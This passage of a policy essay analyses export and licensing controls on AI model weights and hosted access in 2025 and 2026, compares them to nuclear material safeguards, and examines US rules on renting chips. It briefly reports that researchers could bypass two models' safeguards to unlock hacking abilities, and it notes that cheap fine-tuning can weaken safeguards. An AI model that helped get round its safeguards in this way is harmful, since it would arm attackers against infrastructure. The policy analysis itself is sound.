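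The opposing argument is that the First Amendment covers code only when people use it to express something, that people don't use weights that way, and that a rule against releasing dangerous weights targets what the weights can do. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, makes the second point by contrasting source code, which people use to express ideas to each other, with weights, which function mainly as instructions for machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

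The fact that people can't read weights isn't enough to deny them First Amendment protection. People can't read the numbers in a music file either, and the government still couldn't ban a protest song by calling its recording a set of instructions for a loudspeaker. A better distinction is that the song already exists when the musician shares the file, whereas a model has no fixed message and produces different text for each user. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* similarly argues that a model's outputs are hard to see as one person communicating with another, because the model can produce an opinion that its user and everyone at its developer would reject. The article doesn't go as far as saying that weights have no protection at all.

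The claim that the rule targets function is convincing for only some dangers. If the government fears that a model will attack computers by itself, the danger doesn't depend on anyone reading its output. If the government fears that a model will explain to a terrorist how to make a pathogen, the harm comes from what a person learns, and a rule against releasing that model looks much more like a restriction on content. A court could therefore rule differently on two models, or on two reasons for restricting the same model.

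The functional argument is probably stronger for a narrow rule about dangerous capabilities, because the case for protection depends on expressive uses that such a rule would mostly not restrict. But a developer who publishes weights with research notes and invites others to study them could make a serious claim under *Junger*. New Jersey's victory would not defeat that claim, because Defense Distributed lost after refusing to describe its files properly, and an AI company's lawyers are unlikely to do the same.

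### A licence that could survive in court

Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not the weights turn out to be speech. CDT (2024), a digital-rights group, had similarly told the government that it might need to tailor its rules on open models to satisfy the First Amendment. If a licensing system lacks these protections and a court later decides that weights are speech, the court could strike down the whole system at once, possibly during an emergency.

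How demanding a court would be depends on whether it thinks the system targets content.

| Question | If the system is neutral about content | If the system targets content |
|---|---|---|
| How strong must the government's reason be? | Important, and unrelated to suppressing ideas | Compelling |
| How closely must the restriction fit? | It may not burden substantially more speech than necessary | It must be the least restrictive way of achieving the aim |
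| What must the procedure include? | Clear standards and a chance to challenge a refusal in court | Also short deadlines, with the government bearing the burden of going to court and proving its case |

The strictest procedural safeguards come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film censorship system. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it held that a park permit system did not need all of those safeguards, because officials weren't judging what people would say. Government lawyers would compare restrictions on publishing weights to the park permits, while a developer's lawyers would compare them to film censorship.

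A careful Congress would draft the law for the harder case and define the restricted models by measured abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without help. A standard like the Invention Secrecy Act's, which depends on an official's opinion that disclosure would be "detrimental", would be open to Fletcher's objection to the encryption licences. Officials could not refuse a licence because they disliked a model's politics. They would also have to show that the danger was real and that milder measures, such as better safeguards or a short delay for testing, would not work. This would be difficult if people could already download an equally capable model from abroad.

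The government would at least find it easier to prove the danger than it did in the *Progressive* case, where doing so meant confirming the secret. Officials could show a judge the results of tests on a model without revealing its weights, though they might have to keep some test details secret.

Deadlines are the most difficult part. Suppose a developer applies to release a model and the government has 60 days to decide. If testing takes longer, a strict system would require officials either to persuade a judge to extend the restriction or to allow the release, which can't be reversed. Unlimited time would avoid that risk, but officials could then block publication by never answering. A reasonable compromise would let a judge grant short extensions when the government presents specific evidence of danger. Meanwhile, the developer could keep training and testing the model, and could offer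 hosted access if no other rule prevented it.

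## When the controlled item is an AI model: export measures of 2025 and 2026

The United States and China have tried three ways of applying export controls to AI models. An American rule of January 2025 covered the weights of powerful closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and treated a foreigner's use of two hosted models as an export. That October the Chinese government proposed nearly the reverse. Companies could keep letting foreigners use their models, but would need a licence to hand over the weights of their largest ones.

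| Measure | What it controls | What triggers it | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| US classification 4E091, January 2025 | Closed weights trained with at least 10^26 operations | Exporting the weights to any country | Published weights and some weaker closed models |
| US letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Exporting either model, or giving any foreign person access to it | On paper, use by American citizens and permanent residents |
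| China's Announcement 48, October 2026 (draft) | Weights and other core technology of large models | Transferring the technology abroad, if the model crosses one of three thresholds | Hosted access and weights that are already public |

### Closed weights above a threshold

The Biden administration issued the first measure a week before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) combined new limits on chip exports with a control (classification 4E091) on the weights of certain closed models.

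The control covered any model that took at least 10^26 operations, or individual computer calculations, to train. The count included later fine-tuning (Mondaq, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, 2025). Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination unless an exception applied. BIS expected to approve applications for 18 places outside the United States, among them Canada, Japan and Taiwan (Wiley Rein, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI*, 2025), and to refuse applications for all other destinations.

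The control also covered weights trained abroad on certain chips and equipment that were under American export controls. A Brazilian company that trained a large enough model on such chips could have needed American permission to send its weights to Chile.

BIS left out three groups of models:

- models with published weights;
- closed models built on a published one, if the extra training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher;
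- closed models less powerful than the most powerful published one.

The last exclusion makes sense because refusing a licence does little good once a foreign buyer can download a model at least as powerful, and an American company loses a sale. BIS measured power by the number of training operations, so the threshold would have risen automatically with the largest open model. If somebody had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer have been controlled, but one trained with 5 × 10^26 still would have been.

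This arrangement gave foreign developers some influence over American controls, since a large enough open release from China would have exempted American closed models too. The number of training operations is also an imperfect measure of danger. Post-training alone made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking, so the exclusion could have exempted a closed model more dangerous than the largest open one.

None of this had practical effect in January 2025, because BIS did not believe any existing model met the criteria. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the whole rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025)). The official in charge of BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply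 the rule, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

But a year after the press release, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to rescind it. GAO also concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress. Harvard Law Review's date for the rescission, May 2025, is therefore too early.

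A regulation on remote access to chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally rescinded the rule. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) and the National Law Review focus on the changes for chips and don't mention 4E091. But the rescinded rule created that classification, so it has presumably gone too.

### The letter to Anthropic

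On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter about two models that had alarmed the government, rather than using the existing classification for closed weights. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

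Press reports traced the letter to a warning from another American company. The company had told senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing working code to exploit them. Ten days earlier, an executive order had set up a voluntary process for developers to work with the government on releasing their most advanced models.

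Anthropic said that it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. American users lost access too, even though the letter did not forbid them to use the models. An online provider may know a customer's email address, payment card and rough location, but none of these establishes citizenship. With more warning, Anthropic might have built a system to check passports, although many customers would probably have objected.

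Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for litigators, sued the government on 23 June. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. In Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion said that it had lost the tool at the centre of its development "instantaneously" and called the harm "existential". That is a strong word for losing one supplier's newest model for eleven days, but a small company would find it hard to plan around a restriction imposed without notice.

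In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He did not change the requirement for Fable 5. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

The government took two weeks to arrange the kind of selective release that it had failed to arrange in four months for the H5N1 papers. Hosted access made the task much easier, because Anthropic only had to open accounts for the approved organisations.

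The government withdrew the directive on 30 June, 18 days after Lutnick sent it. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had since voluntarily dropped its claims. No court had ruled on whether the letter was lawful.

The episode may still affect other developers, because a developer that fears such a letter has a reason to accept a government request it could legally refuse. Mayer Brown reports that on the day of the partial exemption, another company released its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and gave the government the partners' names. The company described this as a short-term step. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had asked what would stop the government from treating a company such as OpenAI as it had treated Anthropic.

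### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A section of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Mayer Brown thinks that public evidence of the models' hacking abilities supports the concern about foreign military intelligence, but it knows of no precedent for using that section to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The requirement applies even to a Canadian who writes software for lawyers, who is very different from the people the section describes.

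Both grounds also require an export, and the government's theory was that giving a foreign person access to a model "releases" the model to her. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, or treated access to a model as an export.

Suppose a Brazilian student in Boston asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract. The model runs on remote computers, and she receives the summary but never the weights or code. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had treated remote use of software as outside export control if the provider transferred no technology or source code. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes guidance on rented computing in which BIS reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology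 to the user".

An agency can reverse its advisory opinions, but American courts generally expect it to explain why, especially when companies have relied on the old position. Mayer Brown notes that the cloud industry relied widely on these opinions, which were still on BIS's website after the letter.

Harvard Law Review supports the same conclusion with an analogy to object code. Object code is exempt from the deemed-export rule, even though the recipient has the whole program and might, with great effort, reconstruct the source code. The student in Boston has received much less than that, so it would be odd to treat her as having received the model.

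The analogy is weaker if she asks the same question from São Paulo, because sending even object code out of the country is an ordinary export. For customers abroad, Anthropic would need the simpler argument that it sent them an answer and kept the model.

The government's best reply is that a model's abilities can be copied from its answers. In *distillation*, a developer asks someone else's model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, have copied its models' abilities this way. If distillation works well enough, a determined customer can get much of what they would get by stealing the weights.

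Harvard Law Review responds that BIS does not regard potential access to technology as a release of it. Distillation also takes far more questions than most customers ask, so a rule aimed at it could limit bulk use or deny accounts to rival developers without excluding every foreigner. Distillation doesn't explain the alarm that led to the letter either, because a hacker who gets past the safeguards needs one working attack on a power company, not a copy of the model.

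Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has raised a theory that fits this danger better. A single answer might count as controlled technology if it gave the user information needed to make or use a controlled item, and the user would plainly have received that answer. But the letter did not mention individual answers or identify the controlled items they might help make, and BIS could not sensibly license each answer before the model had written it. The theory would better support a rule requiring providers to block answers on defined subjects.

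The published exclusion helps Anthropic less than Harvard Law Review suggests in calling it a plausible way out. Anthropic let many people use Fable 5 but not download it. The company could hardly argue both that its customers never receive the model and that it had already published the model.

Congress has barred the government from using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act against "informational materials", so sanctions law may be no better a basis for such an order, even though the Treasury already uses the act to restrict some cloud services to Russia. Legion argued that this exception protected Fable 5. It claimed in its complaint that the letter exceeded both that act and the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

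Congress has considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, but the bill has not become law. BIS supported it, and Mayer Brown takes its existence as a sign that current law does not go that far. This isn't conclusive, because agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they already have. Even without the bill, BIS claimed some of this power in its November 2026 rule on data centres, partly by treating a change in how a data centre uses a chip as a transfer of the chip. WilmerHale also questions that rule's legal basis, and the rule does not settle whether a model's answers are exports.

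Under the current regulations, I think ordinary hosted access is probably not an export. The government had a much better case for restricting Anthropic's foreign engineers, at least those who worked directly with the weights. Harvard Law Review accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology, which would make it a deemed export. The part of the order with the strongest legal basis therefore also interfered most with research. For two weeks, foreign engineers needed a licence to work on Mythos 5, and that would have included anyone repairing the safeguards that had caused the alarm.

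Mayer Brown offers a narrower reading, in which Commerce wanted to address these two models' hacking abilities, not claim power over AI models in general. If so, BIS could define the worrying abilities and publish a control that applies to every developer. The regulations already contain a temporary category, 0Y521, that could hold such a control. Companies would then know in advance which models needed a licence, though BIS would still have to explain why using one remotely counts as an export.

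### China's Announcement 48

China's proposal avoids that dispute by not covering hosted access. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by a Chinese law firm, the ministries would prohibit exports of six of the AI technologies and require a licence to export the other 17.

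The licence requirement for large models covers much more than finished weights. It includes important checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), source code, architecture design and methods for training the model or running it faster. A model falls under it by crossing any one of three thresholds:

- training took at least 10^26 operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion weights;
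- it ranks among the world's top ten.

The first threshold matches the American rule of 2025 but currently covers no models. ChinaTalk (2026) cites estimates that the largest Chinese training runs have used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Chinese developers are short of computing power, and many use a design called *mixture of experts*, which activates only a small part of the model for each task, so a very large model can be trained with less computing.

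The second threshold catches these models better. ChinaTalk counts four that exceed it, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, and expects several other developers to cross it with their next releases. But developers choose how large to make their models and could avoid the threshold by stopping just below 2 trillion parameters.

The top-ten threshold is the vaguest. The ranking can be for overall performance, a specialised ability, usage, safety or training efficiency, and the draft does not specify which organisation's rankings count. A small model ranked ninth for training efficiency could need a licence even if it had no dangerous abilities.

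Other entries depend on a model's training data or its purpose. The draft would prohibit exporting large models trained on China's "core data" and require a licence for those trained on "important data". The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes important data as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, this licence requirement would not apply if the important data was lawfully public, or if it made up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer met several further conditions. The draft would also prohibit exports of some AI tools that write malicious code and evade detection, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

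Under China's proposed controls, whether a company needed a licence would depend heavily on how it reached its foreign customers. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that access through websites, apps and programming interfaces would remain outside the restrictions. A developer in Shanghai could therefore offer a 3-trillion-weight model to customers in India without a licence if it ran the model on its computers in Shanghai. Putting the weights on rented computers in Mumbai would count as an export. If the developer owned those computers, it might qualify for an automatic licence.

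Weights that are already public would not need a licence. This would cover Kimi K3's published weights, even though the model is over the size limit, but Moonshot's unpublished training methods could still need one. For future open releases, the ministry has promised streamlined procedures such as automatic licensing. This is less than an exemption, because a developer might still have to apply before publishing, and the government would keep a power it could later use more strictly. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that companies can't rely on any of these concessions until the final rules appear.

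One duty already applies. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies with the Ministry of Commerce, including transfers already under way. They must do so if they:

- sell the technology to a foreign buyer;
- license it for use abroad, which includes licensing model weights;
- come under foreign ownership or control;
- make any other kind of transfer that the ministry later specifies.

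The clause on ownership responds to a recent case. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents that had moved to Singapore, but Chinese officials had the deal reversed after a security review. ChinaTalk expects similar deals to need an export licence in future, even if the company has moved abroad.

It is less clear whether a developer must register before posting weights for anyone to download. Open-weight models usually come with a licence that foreigners may accept, which could bring the models under the clause on licensing. The registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. But the form also requires details of who will receive the technology and what they will do with it, and a developer who posts weights publicly can't know these things. Akin considers the scope of the duty to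 register unsettled.

### Opposite lines, and what might explain them

For a few weeks in 2026, American rules allowed a company to publish a model's weights but not to let the model answer a foreigner's question. The Chinese draft would require permission to publish the weights of a very large model, but not to answer such questions. The National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) observes that the Chinese proposal separates underlying technology, such as weights, from the products and services built on it, a distinction the American letter did not make.

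The difference makes sense if the two governments feared different things. When a company hosts its model, the weights stay at home, which helps a government that fears competitors will copy the technology. If the fear is that hackers will use the model, keeping the weights at home does not help as long as foreigners can still open accounts.

China's official explanation emphasises safety. A ministry spokesperson cited the risk that malicious groups would use AI to attack infrastructure and government systems, and said that managing these technologies would help keep AI under human control. The ban on exporting malicious-code tools fits that explanation, but the thresholds for large models fit it less well, because a high ranking for usage or training efficiency indicates commercial success rather than danger. ChinaTalk classifies the controls on large models as mainly protecting intellectual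 property, and I find that more persuasive. However, ChinaTalk also points out that Xi Jinping treats intellectual property as part of national security.

### What Chinese developers have done so far

The consultation closed on 15 November. Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the list as a draft on 17 November, as did Akin in an overview dated 20 November. Registration continues until the revised list takes effect.

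The draft gives developers an incentive to publish very large models before the final rules arrive, because technology already public by then would be exempt, or to keep new models below 2 trillion weights. Early publication would spread powerful weights sooner, even though officials defend the measure on safety grounds. Staying below the threshold would conflict with Alibaba's plan, announced in September, to develop models with between 5 and 10 trillion weights.

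It is too early to attribute a particular release to either incentive. Z.ai's delay in publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, for example, came before the announcement. Automatic licences could also make the final rules mostly a formality for open releases, so a developer might reasonably wait to see how the ministry uses them.

### The four tests

*Does the regime have separate rules for conduct and dissemination?* All three measures let companies train models at home without a licence. The letter separated the two least well, because it required a licence for foreign employees whose work was part of the research. The Chinese draft could also affect joint research with foreign teams and code sharing within international companies, though the ministry has proposed automatic licences for some collaboration.

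Only the June 2026 order tested whether the separation between permitting development and restricting spread would last in a crisis. Officials restricted access to the models without ordering Anthropic to stop developing them, so in that narrow sense the separation survived. But Americans lost the use of both models, which the order did not require, and the restriction lasted only 18 days. The earlier American rule was never tested because the government abandoned it before companies had to comply, and China's list is untested because it is still a draft.

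*Did it bind people outside the jurisdiction?* The 2025 rule would have covered weights trained abroad on controlled chips, but nobody had to obey that part. The letter affected customers worldwide because they depended on an American company's computers. It had no effect on foreign developers, and Legion's engineers in Canada could have switched to a Chinese model. China's ownership clause is meant to reach companies that move abroad, and the Manus case suggests that officials can enforce such a rule while the founders or staff still have ties to China. Officials have no similar leverage over people without such ties who have downloaded Kimi K3.

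*Did the restricted thing stay restricted?* Classification 4E091 never restricted anything in practice. Anthropic's customers lost access as soon as the company switched the models off, which worked because Anthropic had never released the weights. No publisher or virologist in the earlier cases could have withdrawn a result so completely. The ministries in Beijing have exempted whatever Chinese developers have already published, conceding that released weights cannot be withdrawn.

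## Material chokepoints: why nuclear knowledge could leak without spreading the bomb

Nobody can withdraw nuclear information once it is public, either. The main ideas behind the hydrogen bomb have been in print since 1979, and the basic physics of fission for much longer, yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons.

Many governments never wanted the bomb, or gave up the idea in return for an ally's protection. Those that did want it needed highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a country can make only in large, expensive plants that are hard to hide. These materials are a *chokepoint*, a scarce and detectable input without which people cannot turn dangerous knowledge into a dangerous capability.

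### How inspectors count uranium and plutonium

Uranium bombs use uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, so an enrichment plant has to raise that share. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a country has to separate it chemically from highly radioactive waste. During the Second World War, more than 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went to the two sites that produced these materials. About 4% went to the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs.

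Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors need to know how much missing material should worry them. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA defines a *significant quantity* as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. The figures allow for losses during processing.

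Inspectors also need to know how quickly a country could use the material it diverted. The IAEA estimates that a well-prepared country could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days. It would need one to three months if it started from used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months if it started from low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore have to check separated plutonium much more often than low-enriched uranium fuel.

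Inspectors compare the amount of material a plant should have with the amount they find. Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships out 90 kg. It should have 310 kg left. If inspectors find 309 kg, small measurement errors probably explain the difference. If they find 301 kg, more than a significant quantity is missing. The annual balance can reveal that a country has been removing a little every month, and inspectors also visit during the year to catch a large theft sooner. Cameras and seals make it harder to falsify records or replace fuel with dummies.

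Large plants make this difficult, because a measurement error of 0.1% at a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year is 8 kg, or one significant quantity. The thresholds may also be too high. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. Adopting that figure would require about twice as many inspections from the IAEA, which is already short of money. The official threshold therefore partly reflects how much governments are willing to pay for inspections.

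Accounting also works only for material that inspectors know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret enrichment programme alongside its declared facilities. The IAEA began reforms in 1993 that led to a 1997 model agreement, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it.

Governments also restrict the equipment. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on which nuclear materials and equipment need an export licence. Members generally require the buyer to accept inspections. In 1992 they extended the controls to dual-use goods, such as precision machine tools.

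### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested how much protection secrecy about bomb design provided on its own. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown country that would get the bomb next.

The laboratory hired physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had no weapons experience. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began in 1964, and Robert Selden joined later. The laboratory asked them to use only unclassified information to design a nuclear explosive that would give a small country significant influence abroad. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing, and the laboratory's weapons experts worked out what the result would have been.

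By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory judged credible. Officials classified it, although its authors had seen no secrets. (Under the rules on Restricted Data, a bomb design is secret whoever thinks of it.)

The experiment is good evidence that secrecy about design would not stop a government with a few capable physicists. It is weaker evidence about terrorists, because nobody had to build the device, and a group without a laboratory would have had to actually carry out the experiments. The participants also didn't have to produce any uranium or plutonium, which for most countries would have been the hardest part.

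### How the Khan network weakened the chokepoint

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands from 1972 to 1975 for a company that did research for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium in centrifuges. Khan helped translate documents about one of its newer centrifuges, and he returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of the companies that supplied the parts.

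Pakistan ordered parts from some of those companies and could build a weapon about a decade later. Khan and his associates then sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran from 1987, and later to North Korea and Libya. They bought from many countries and hid who the final customer was, so a manufacturer might receive an order for ordinary-looking metal tubes and never learn what they were for.

In October 2003, American and European officials had the ship *BBC China* diverted to Italy, where they removed centrifuge parts that a Malaysian factory had made for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December. It also handed over documents, bought from the network, that described a nuclear weapon.

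Libya had a weapon design but no bomb, because it had not produced the enriched uranium. Pakistan got the bomb because Khan had stolen knowledge of how to make that scarce material. Secrecy therefore mattered most for information that could remove the chokepoint. The Atomic Energy Commission understood this in 1960, when it worried that centrifuges would work in plants small enough to hide. Centrifuges also need far less electricity than the older method of enrichment.

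Even with centrifuges, the bomb remained hard to build. Pakistan still needed years, although Khan had inside knowledge, a government's money and a list of suppliers.

### Copying a model takes an afternoon

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A one-gigabit internet connection carries a billion bits a second, so it can copy the file in 8,000 seconds, or about two and a quarter hours. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would take a little over six hours at the same precision.

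An IAEA audit can detect the theft of 25 kg of uranium because the store is left 25 kg short. The same kind of audit would not detect that someone had copied a model, because the original would still be there.

If AI has a chokepoint, it is more likely to be the specialised chips that train and run models. How much they constrain people depends on what people want to do. The estimates below are for the same one-trillion-weight model and use Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. They assume training took 2 × 10^25 operations, about as many as the largest Chinese runs so far, and that the chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed.

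| Stage | What it takes | How far scarce chips constrain it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | About 6,500 chips for three months | Strongly |
| Copying | A network connection or a disk | Not at all |
| Adapting | A few dozen chips for about an hour, for a small change such as weakening safeguards | Slightly, though large improvements take far more |
| Running at scale | At least 13 chips for one copy, and thousands to serve a large public | Slightly for one copy, strongly for mass use |

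The computation needed to adapt a model depends on how much new text it learns from. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight for each token (a word or part of a word). If 50 billion of the weights are active at a time, training on 100 million tokens takes 3 × 10^19 operations, less than two millionths of the original run. Teaching a model difficult new skills can take much longer, so access to chips would still limit a group that wanted to improve a downloaded model substantially.

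The number of chips needed to run the model depends mainly on memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill about 13 chips. Compressing the weights reduces that number, usually with some loss of quality. One copy can answer many users at once, but a company with millions of customers would need many copies, and so would an attacker trying to search a huge amount of software for flaws quickly.

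Every new bomb needs more uranium or plutonium, so a country that cannot enrich uranium gains little from another country's bomb design. An AI model needs training only once, and a group that cannot train a powerful one can download a copy and needs only the chips to run it.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could apparently rent the same chips elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing to customers in China.

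The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, is meant to close this route. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "a significant volume of computing power" to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Officials will decide applications case by case.

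The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Brazil starts renting large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were doing so before the rule took effect had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media.

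Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, because officials fear buyers there will pass them on. Companies with an American parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations.

A "significant volume" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. TechCrunch estimates that the limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials add together the computing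 of data centres that function as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading work across them.

The bureau says it wants to keep restricted companies from both "training or running" advanced models, but the threshold is much better suited to preventing training. At 40% of their maximum speed, 750 chips would need about two years to complete a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations and more than ten years for one of 10^26, but they could hold more than 50 copies of the one-trillion-weight model.

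A lower threshold would do more to restrict running models, but it would also affect many ordinary businesses. Jones Day reports a broader provision that requires a licence to use remote computing to train or supply models for the restricted companies. None of this would apply to a criminal group in Europe that rented 13 chips to run a model it had downloaded.

The threshold plays a role similar to the IAEA's significant quantity, but chips have no equivalent of the IAEA. According to the National Law Review, officials expect exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, including who owns those customers. If a data centre refuses to provide enough information, the exporter must resolve that warning sign before shipping. A front company with false ownership papers could still get through, much as Khan's middlemen did. The 750 chips together use only about half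 a megawatt, before cooling, so they are also easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant.

Some host governments have begun to collect their own information. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia will require data centres to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use. The Commerce Department also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. But the American rule is unilateral, unlike IAEA inspections, which countries agreed to by treaty. A host country that resents the rule may not look very hard for violations.

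According to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, the bureau claims that renting these chips to Chinese companies has broken American rules since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about earlier data centres contestable. The bureau's position now gives companies that thought they were obeying the law a reason to say as little as possible about what they did.

Most export controls allow research but restrict who receives the results. This rule tries to stop Chinese companies from doing the research by denying them the equipment, which makes it more like the restrictions on enrichment plants than the letter to Anthropic.

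### Can scarce chips still protect anything?

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but "only at the right chokepoints".

I think the choice of what to restrict should depend on whether officials can identify the recipient and whether the item can multiply after it leaves. Advanced chips do fairly well on both counts, because few companies make them, the exporter knows its immediate customer, and the customer can't use one chip to make another. Published weights do badly on both, because officials can't easily identify everyone who downloads them and each recipient can make more copies.

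American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* argues for restricting computing because it is one of the few ingredients of AI that are both scarce and open to supply-chain controls, and because American companies own a large share of it. China already has plenty of data, manufacturing capacity and skilled people.

Chinese companies have rented chips across Southeast Asia, which suggests that the restrictions left them short of chips at home. In January 2026 the United States relaxed its policy and introduced case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concludes that the sales help Chinese developers make up for a shortage of computing for training, at least in the short term.

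That decision also shows that a chokepoint can fail for non-technical reasons, because the government controlling it can decide to open it. The January rule, as published in the Federal Register, capped shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of those to American customers and required buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users. But ten months later, the same bureau was restricting Chinese companies' access to rented H200s abroad. Nuclear suppliers have sometimes bent their rules too, but they have not generally sold weapons-grade uranium to a rival for commercial gain.

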